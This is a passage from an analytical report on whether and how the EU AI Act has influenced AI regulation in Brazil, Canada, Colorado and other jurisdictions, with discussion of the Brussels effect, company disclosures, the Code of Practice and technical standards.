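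Emulation fits the original draft best. Mendes and Kira write that the bill puts Brazil "on par with more developed economies", an argument about the country's standing. The commission studied foreign law, but in 2022 the AI Act had no results to learn from. Competition may have contributed to the stall, since technology companies warned that mandatory payments would drive AI training abroad, though it is unclear how many deputies this persuaded. TozziniFreire attributes the delay to political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the election calendar.

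### Canada

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which would also have replaced the country's privacy law for business. AIDA would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems, monitor them and publish a plain description of each. Serious offences would have carried fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue. The bill left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations.

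The evidence of European influence is unusually direct. In a 2023 guide to the bill, the innovation ministry wrote that it had designed AIDA's risk-based approach and key definitions to align with the EU AI Act, the OECD's principles and a risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). That November, the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments to bring the bill closer to the AI Act. They included duties for general-purpose systems and a list of high-impact uses such as hiring, health care and policing. The list also covered the moderation and ranking of online content, which the AI Act does not treat as high-risk.

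The ministry's stated reason was partly commercial. It wanted other countries to recognise Canadian companies as meeting high standards, a motive closest to competition for markets. But the ministry also named the OECD's principles and an American framework as models, so it did not copy the EU alone.

The parliamentary record shows that the House of Commons approved C-27 in principle in April 2023 and sent it to the industry committee, which never finished its work on the bill. Parliament's session ended on 6 January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister. All unfinished government bills lapsed as a result, including C-27, so AIDA failed without ever being voted down.

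The end of the session is therefore poor evidence that Canada turned against the EU model, although AIDA had serious critics. They objected that the government had consulted the public too little before introducing the bill, and that the ministry responsible for promoting the AI industry would also enforce the law. The clearer decision came in June 2025, when the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that Canada would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". Competition could also explain this shift, this time away from the EU.

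### Colorado

Colorado's 2024 act required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It covered systems that played a substantial part in "consequential decisions" about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. Commentators often compare it with the AI Act. National Law Review's *Rocky Mountain Rewrite* (2026), for example, calls its focus on high-risk systems similar to the EU's.

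The evidence that this similarity comes from borrowing from Europe is weak. A California bill of January 2023 already used the terms "consequential decision" and "algorithmic discrimination" and divided duties between a "developer" and a "deployer". The European Commission's proposal had called the deployer a "user", and the European Parliament officially changed the term to "deployer" only in June 2023. The shared use of "deployer" may therefore reflect American influence on Europe, or no influence in either direction.

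Diffusion between American states explains the text of Colorado's act much better than borrowing from the EU does. Much of the act's wording matches a Connecticut bill that legislators were debating at the same time, and that bill's sponsor led a group of state lawmakers on AI policy that included Colorado's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez. The Colorado act let companies defend themselves by following NIST's framework and, unlike the EU AI Act, required no conformity assessment. American legislators had heard of the EU act, and some of its vocabulary may have reached Colorado indirectly.

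Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the state's AI act in May 2024 "with reservations", warning of complex compliance duties and a patchwork of state laws (Ropes & Gray, *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care*, 2026). Legislators failed to amend it in 2025 and delayed its start to 30 June 2026. On 14 May 2026, Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaces the act from January 2027. The new law covers only automated technology used to make consequential decisions. It drops the duties to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and to carry out impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

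Gilardi notes that governments' decisions to abandon policies can also spread by diffusion. Goodwin suggests that something similar happened in Colorado, listing the EU's May 2026 agreement to delay its high-risk rules among the signs of concern that led the state to set up a committee on its AI act. The dates make this unlikely, because the committee had to meet, report and have its recommendations passed into law before 14 May. Colorado's politicians could have known about the delay that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, but Polis had wanted changes since 2024.

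There is more evidence of federal coercion. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and told officials to look for ways to withhold some federal funds from states with burdensome ones. The order singled out Colorado's act for criticism. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that, after a lawsuit in federal court, the state's attorney general said he would not enforce the act that summer. This pressure probably made repeal easier, but a local campaign for it was already under way.

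### Governments that chose another model

The United States had no equivalent of the AI Act before Trump returned to office. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 worked mainly through existing agencies, federal purchasing and reports from companies that trained the largest models. Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term. His order of 23 January 2025 made it policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and the December order called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told European leaders that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The Trump administration thus rejected the EU model on grounds of competitiveness, but the earlier absence of a federal law was due more to division in Congress.

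The British government rejected the EU's approach. In a policy paper of July 2022, it said the EU had based its proposal on product-safety law and used a relatively fixed definition of AI, and wrote, "we do not believe this approach is right for the UK". In a white paper of March 2023, it set out five principles, including fairness and transparency, and asked existing regulators to apply them without a new statute. It argued that rigid rules could hold back innovation and soon go out of date. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised legislation for the most powerful models, but such a law would cover far less than the AI Act.

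In July 2021, three months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act, Japan's economy ministry concluded that binding rules covering all AI systems were "unnecessary at the moment". It preferred guidelines, backed by existing laws such as those on privacy and product liability. Japan's AI law of May 2025 follows the same approach. It promotes AI research and use, creates a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and lets the government investigate harmful cases and advise companies, but it contains no fines.

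British and Japanese officials had both studied the EU proposal. Dolowitz and Marsh count negative lessons, or lessons about what not to do, as policy transfer. By that definition, the AI Act influenced Britain's policy even though Britain adopted none of it. Someone who counted only similar laws would miss this influence.

### Spread by treaty

A government can also adopt AI rules by joining a treaty. The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. Dolowitz and Marsh would place this between free choice and imposition, because a government joins voluntarily but then has a duty to act.

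The convention requires its parties to make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must adopt measures on transparency, accountability, equality and privacy, provide remedies for violations, and require people to assess and manage risks throughout a system's life. They must also consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium. The convention has no list of high-risk systems, no conformity assessment and no fines, and each party decides largely for itself how to meet its duties.

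The EU had a strong position in the negotiations over the Council of Europe's convention on AI. In November 2022, EU member states authorised the European Commission to negotiate for the EU on matters within its powers, so one negotiator largely represented 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 members. The Commission's main aim was a text compatible with the AI Act. Negotiators finished in March 2024, the day after the European Parliament approved the Act. The EU intends to carry out the convention through the Act and other existing EU laws. The convention's definition of AI, however, follows the OECD's almost word for word.

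The EU compromised on how far the convention covers private companies. The Commission favoured full coverage, while the United States, which took part as an observer, wanted the duties to fall mainly on public bodies. The convention applies fully to public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each party can either apply the same duties or address the risks by "other appropriate measures". National security activities are exempt.

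The EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Israel, Norway, Iceland, Georgia, Moldova, Andorra and San Marino signed the convention on the first day. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025, Switzerland in March and Ukraine in May. Signing does not bind a country to the convention's duties. The convention can enter into force only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members, and none had done so by mid-2025.

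Several signatories of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI had already chosen a different domestic model. Japan signed three months before it passed an AI law without fines, and Canada signed a month after its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed. The Biden administration signed for the United States four months before Trump took office and began to dismantle its AI policy.

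## The Brussels effect: how EU rules spread through markets

EU rules can reach other countries without governments there passing a law or signing a treaty, because companies find it easier to follow one set of rules everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. EU politicians have since adopted the idea, and many expected the AI Act to be the next example.

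### Bradford's five conditions

*Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) starts with the example of California. Companies that sell there must meet the state's strict environmental rules, and many make all their products to that standard because a single production process is cheaper. Bradford argues that the EU can influence the world market in the same way, but only under five conditions.

The Brussels effect depends partly on market size. The relevant factors are how much a company sells in the EU compared with elsewhere and how much it would cost to adapt. An EU directive on scrap cars, which regulates toxic metals and recyclable parts, affected Japanese and Korean manufacturers because they sold many cars in the EU, but had little effect on American manufacturers, who sold virtually none there.

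The EU also needs regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write detailed rules and the power to punish companies that break them. It must prefer strict rules, since a company that meets the strictest standard usually meets the others too. And the targets of its rules must be inelastic, meaning they can't move away. Consumers stay in Europe when product rules tighten, whereas a high tax on financial transactions could drive trading to other financial centres.

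These four conditions give the EU power only over what foreign companies do in Europe. Its rules become global when a company's product or conduct is also non-divisible, meaning the company cannot sensibly keep a separate version for Europe. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gives several reasons for this. Two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. Engineers may be unable to separate European users' data from other people's. Even where two versions are possible, a single version may be cheaper, or the company may not want to tell other customers that it protects Europeans better.

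Bradford calls this corporate behaviour the de facto Brussels effect. The de jure Brussels effect occurs when foreign governments adopt rules similar to the EU's. In her 2014 account, companies that already comply with EU rules lobby their own governments for similar ones, so that their domestic competitors bear the same costs. By 2021 she also included governments that use EU law as a template because it is detailed, available in many languages and backed by technical assistance.

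The broader definition matters for AI. Brazil's experts drafted their bill in 2022 and South Korea passed its act in 2024, before any company had to comply with the EU's high-risk duties, so companies that had already paid to comply cannot have prompted either text. At most, Brazil and South Korea used the EU's rules as a template, which is hard to distinguish from the emulation and learning that diffusion researchers study.

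### Four kinds of influence

In *EU AI Act*, Greenleaf complains that people use "the Brussels effect" loosely for any way EU standards spread, and distinguishes four such ways. A case adapted from Okoro and Radeljić's *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) shows the differences. A company in Lagos calculates credit scores that a German bank uses to decide on loans.

| Kind of influence | What happens in the example |
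|---|---|
| Extraterritorial application | The AI Act binds the company in Lagos because the bank uses its scores in the EU |
| De facto Brussels effect | The company gives Nigerian borrowers the same safeguards, although no law requires it |
| De jure Brussels effect | Nigeria's parliament passes a law like the AI Act |
| International agreements and standards | Nigeria adopts a treaty or technical standard that the EU helped to shape |

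Evidence of a de facto Brussels effect has to come from what a company does for customers outside Europe, because a company that follows the AI Act for its European business is only obeying the law. Greenleaf thinks the GDPR influenced foreign statutes because legislatures copied it, not through the market mechanism Bradford describes. China's PIPL fits that view, since its drafters cited foreign laws as their models.

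### Hiring software and general-purpose models

Non-divisibility varies greatly between AI products. Suppose a company sells employers in Germany and Texas software that ranks job applicants. Once the high-risk duties apply, the system it sells in Germany must have technical documentation, logs, instructions and a way for a person to overrule the ranking. The company can add most of these for European customers alone. It also has no reason to complete a conformity assessment for a product it sells only in Texas.

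The ranking model is harder to divide. If the company retrains it on better data to meet EU requirements, keeping the old model for Texas means maintaining two systems, one of which it knows is worse. The de facto effect may therefore extend to the model but not to the paperwork or the overrule button. Alex Engler's 2022 Brookings Institution analysis, *The EU AI Act will have global impact but a limited Brussels effect*, treats AI in products separately from AI in services such as hiring. A worldwide job platform, where employers and applicants in many countries use the same system, is much harder to split than software installed for one employer.

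General-purpose models support Bradford's argument more strongly. Training a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and some EU duties apply to training. The Act requires providers to have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, including when rights holders refuse to let companies mine their works. A developer cannot remove a novel from the European copy of a model without training another model. Safety tests also cover a model wherever people use it.

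But the developer can also release the model late in Europe or not at all. Euronews (2026) reports that the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, compared 375 language models released between June 2018 and May 2026. Companies had delayed or withheld 11% of the advanced releases in Europe compared with the United States, and the study attributed this to data protection rules. In 2024, for example, Meta withheld image-reading versions of its Llama models from EU users, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Bradford wrote that abandoning the EU market is rarely an option, and the figure mostly supports her, because about nine in ten advanced releases were not delayed or withheld. Still, even when training is indivisible, companies can easily release a model in some markets and not others, or add filters or notices for European users alone.

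### A forecast from 2022

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applied Bradford's theory to the European Commission's draft of the AI Act. It tentatively concluded that both de facto and de jure effects were likely for parts of the draft, and that the de facto effect was most likely among large American technology companies selling high-risk systems.

"The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence", a 2022 paper by Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, expected companies to offer EU-compliant versions outside the EU for medical devices, some software for managing workers, some legal technology and some systems that sort people by biometric traits. It considered this less likely for credit scoring and government systems, whose markets are more regional. The main reason it gave for expecting companies to keep a single version was the cost of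 "early forking", where a developer changes a basic feature early on and must then maintain two versions. The Commission had estimated that compliance would add 6–10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, while a study it commissioned put the figure as high as 17%. A company pays much of this only once, so extending the compliant version to other countries may cost little more.

Nobody can test this part of the forecast until the high-risk duties apply, and even then the test will be imperfect. Systems already on the market when the duties take effect are exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The "Digital Omnibus" on AI* (2026), and public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. A company could keep selling an old version in Europe for some time, though AI products change so often that many will probably lose the exemption quickly.

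Siegmann and Anderljung were right that the EU might add duties for general-purpose models, which the Commission's draft lacked, and that the United States was unlikely to pass stricter legislation than the EU. Their prediction about foreign governments has been less accurate. They thought trade with the EU would encourage similar laws and that the Act's high-risk requirements might become an international "gold standard". *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, found few imitators: Peru had passed two laws modelled on the EU's approach, and only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Neither draft has become law. South Korea's act is the best evidence for their prediction, but it is much weaker than the EU's.

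### What the sceptics dispute

Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, accept that the Act may become a global standard but worry about what would spread. The Act's product-safety method treats risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. They argue that this misses hard-to-measure harms to rights and harms that build up from many small acts. A country that copied the Act would copy these weaknesses, and the EU would have exported its legal technique to the detriment of its values.

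Almada and Radu's argument assumes that countries copy the Act whole, and so far they have not. The drafters of Brazil's bill noticed the same gap in the Act and added rights that individuals can enforce. South Korea did end up with weak protection for rejected job applicants, but that was because its own ministry read the law narrowly. The argument is stronger for the Council of Europe's convention, where the EU mainly wanted compatibility with the Act, because a weak model does the most damage when it limits a treaty that might have corrected its flaws.

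Their point also weakens one of Bradford's conditions. If the Act is not especially strict about rights, a company that complies with it will not automatically satisfy a stricter country. Almada counts this as one source of "friction". Another is that many countries lack the lawyers and engineers to apply such technical rules. He distinguishes friction from active resistance, which comes from companies that would rather fight the EU's rules than extend them, and from governments that want their own approach. Mok, in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, makes a similar point about governments that want AI models trained on their own languages and cultures.

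Google and Meta, for example, have opposed Brazil's bill. Bradford could reply that companies start lobbying for EU-style rules only after they have paid to comply with the EU's own, and they have hardly begun to do so for high-risk systems. If large suppliers of hiring software still oppose such laws several years after 2027, her account of the de jure effect will look wrong for AI.

Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, doubts that governments learn how to regulate AI only from the EU. He draws on Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of "experimentalist governance", in which governments that face the same problem and do not know what works each try their own rules, watch the others and borrow selectively. Crum thinks the theory fits AI better than it fit privacy because AI's risks are more uncertain, its market may be less concentrated, and companies need regulation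 to make customers trust their products. He also finds the AI Act largely procedural, with much left for later decisions.

South Korea's act, with its European structure and Canadian vocabulary, looks much like the borrowing Crum describes. So does the EU's use of the OECD's definition of AI. But learning in Crum's sense requires governments to compare results, and most of the new laws have produced very few. It also requires governments to want roughly the same thing, and at the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign even a general statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that China and every EU member state supported. Crum places his theory and Bradford's at different points on one spectrum, so almost any mixture of EU influence and local invention fits somewhere on it.

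### What companies' disclosures show

The most frequently quoted evidence for a de facto effect comes from *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), a survey of 2,972 large companies by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO. Its researchers used a language model to extract information from public documents, checked at least 10% of the sample by hand, and invited companies to correct the results. They found that 13% of the companies publicly said they followed a formal AI governance framework. (One page gives 28.7%, apparently by mistake.) Of that 13%, 53% cited the AI Act and 12% cited NIST's framework.

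A later analysis by the Foundation found that 47% of the companies citing the Act were outside the EU, according to Hajdari's Euronews article *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules from Washington to Tokyo*. An opinion piece in The Brussels Times, *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, uses the same data to argue that it may be too soon to dismiss the effect.

These percentages represent few companies. Thirteen per cent of 2,972 is about 386 companies, of which about 205 cite the Act and about 96 are based outside the EU. Those 96 make up 3% of the sample, and the researchers deliberately favoured large companies, which are more likely to operate in Europe.

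EU companies are also much more likely to cite the Act. About 109 of them do, out of at most 676 in the sample, which is the number of European companies outside the UK. That is a rate of at least 16%, compared with about 4% for companies based elsewhere. One would expect this gap if companies mostly cite the Act because it binds them.

The Act can bind the foreign companies, as Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO point out. Hajdari explains this too, despite first writing that these companies have no legal obligation to follow it. American companies make up 35% of the foreign group, and many of them have large European businesses. Others may cite the Act because a European customer demands it in a contract, which Okoro and Radeljić treat as a separate kind of exposure. The data do not show how many companies fall into each group.

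Citing the Act is not the same as complying with it. Only 12.4% of all the companies reported a policy ensuring human oversight of their AI systems, although the Act makes such oversight a central duty for high-risk uses. The figures show that the Act is the best-known reference point among companies that name one. To demonstrate a de facto effect, researchers would have to compare how the same company treats customers inside and outside the EU.

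### The Code of Practice

General-purpose models offer an earlier test because their providers already have duties. The Act lets them demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, while the chapter on safety and security is only for providers of the most capable models.

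Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the whole code by the start of August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The large Chinese developers were not on the Commission's first list of signatories. The Act still applies to companies that do not sign the code.

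The signatures are weak evidence that the code changed what companies do. Companies that sign the safety chapter must write a framework for managing severe risks, test their models against it and report to the Commission's AI Office. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published such frameworks by May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, promised to do the same. The code's drafters therefore based much of it on existing company practice. A California law enacted in September 2025 also requires large developers to publish such frameworks, so a company that updates one today may be responding to California as much as to the EU.

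Training data is a better test, since leading developers had been disclosing little about it. The Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, which people outside Europe can read too. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* describes this duty as potentially the biggest breakthrough yet in getting developers to be more open, but reports that the largest ones are skirting it. Stronger enforcement could change this. The Commission gained the power to fine these providers only in August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

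### Standards bodies

Technical standards can spread EU rules to countries that have no interest in copying the AI Act. Greenleaf points out that if the EU gets its policies into international standards, national standards will often follow. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing the standards for the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems. The international bodies ISO and IEC have had a joint committee on AI since 2017, with members from the United States, China and many other countries.

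Much of the influence so far has run towards Europe. Under long-standing agreements, CEN and CENELEC can adopt an international standard instead of writing a new one, and they have done so for basic AI terminology. They could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how organisations should manage AI, because it lets an organisation assess risks in light of its own objectives, whereas the Act is concerned with risks to other people's health, safety and rights. The European bodies therefore drafted a separate quality management standard and opened it for public comment in October 2025.

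That draft could in turn influence ISO and IEC, because some experts and companies take part in both processes. A manufacturer that sells worldwide would prefer one standard to two, so Bradford's mechanism also applies within standards committees. Almada expects shared standards and concepts to keep countries' AI rules mutually understandable even where the duties differ. He also warns of regulatory "monocultures", in which many countries rely on the same concepts and a change in technology could undermine all their laws at once.
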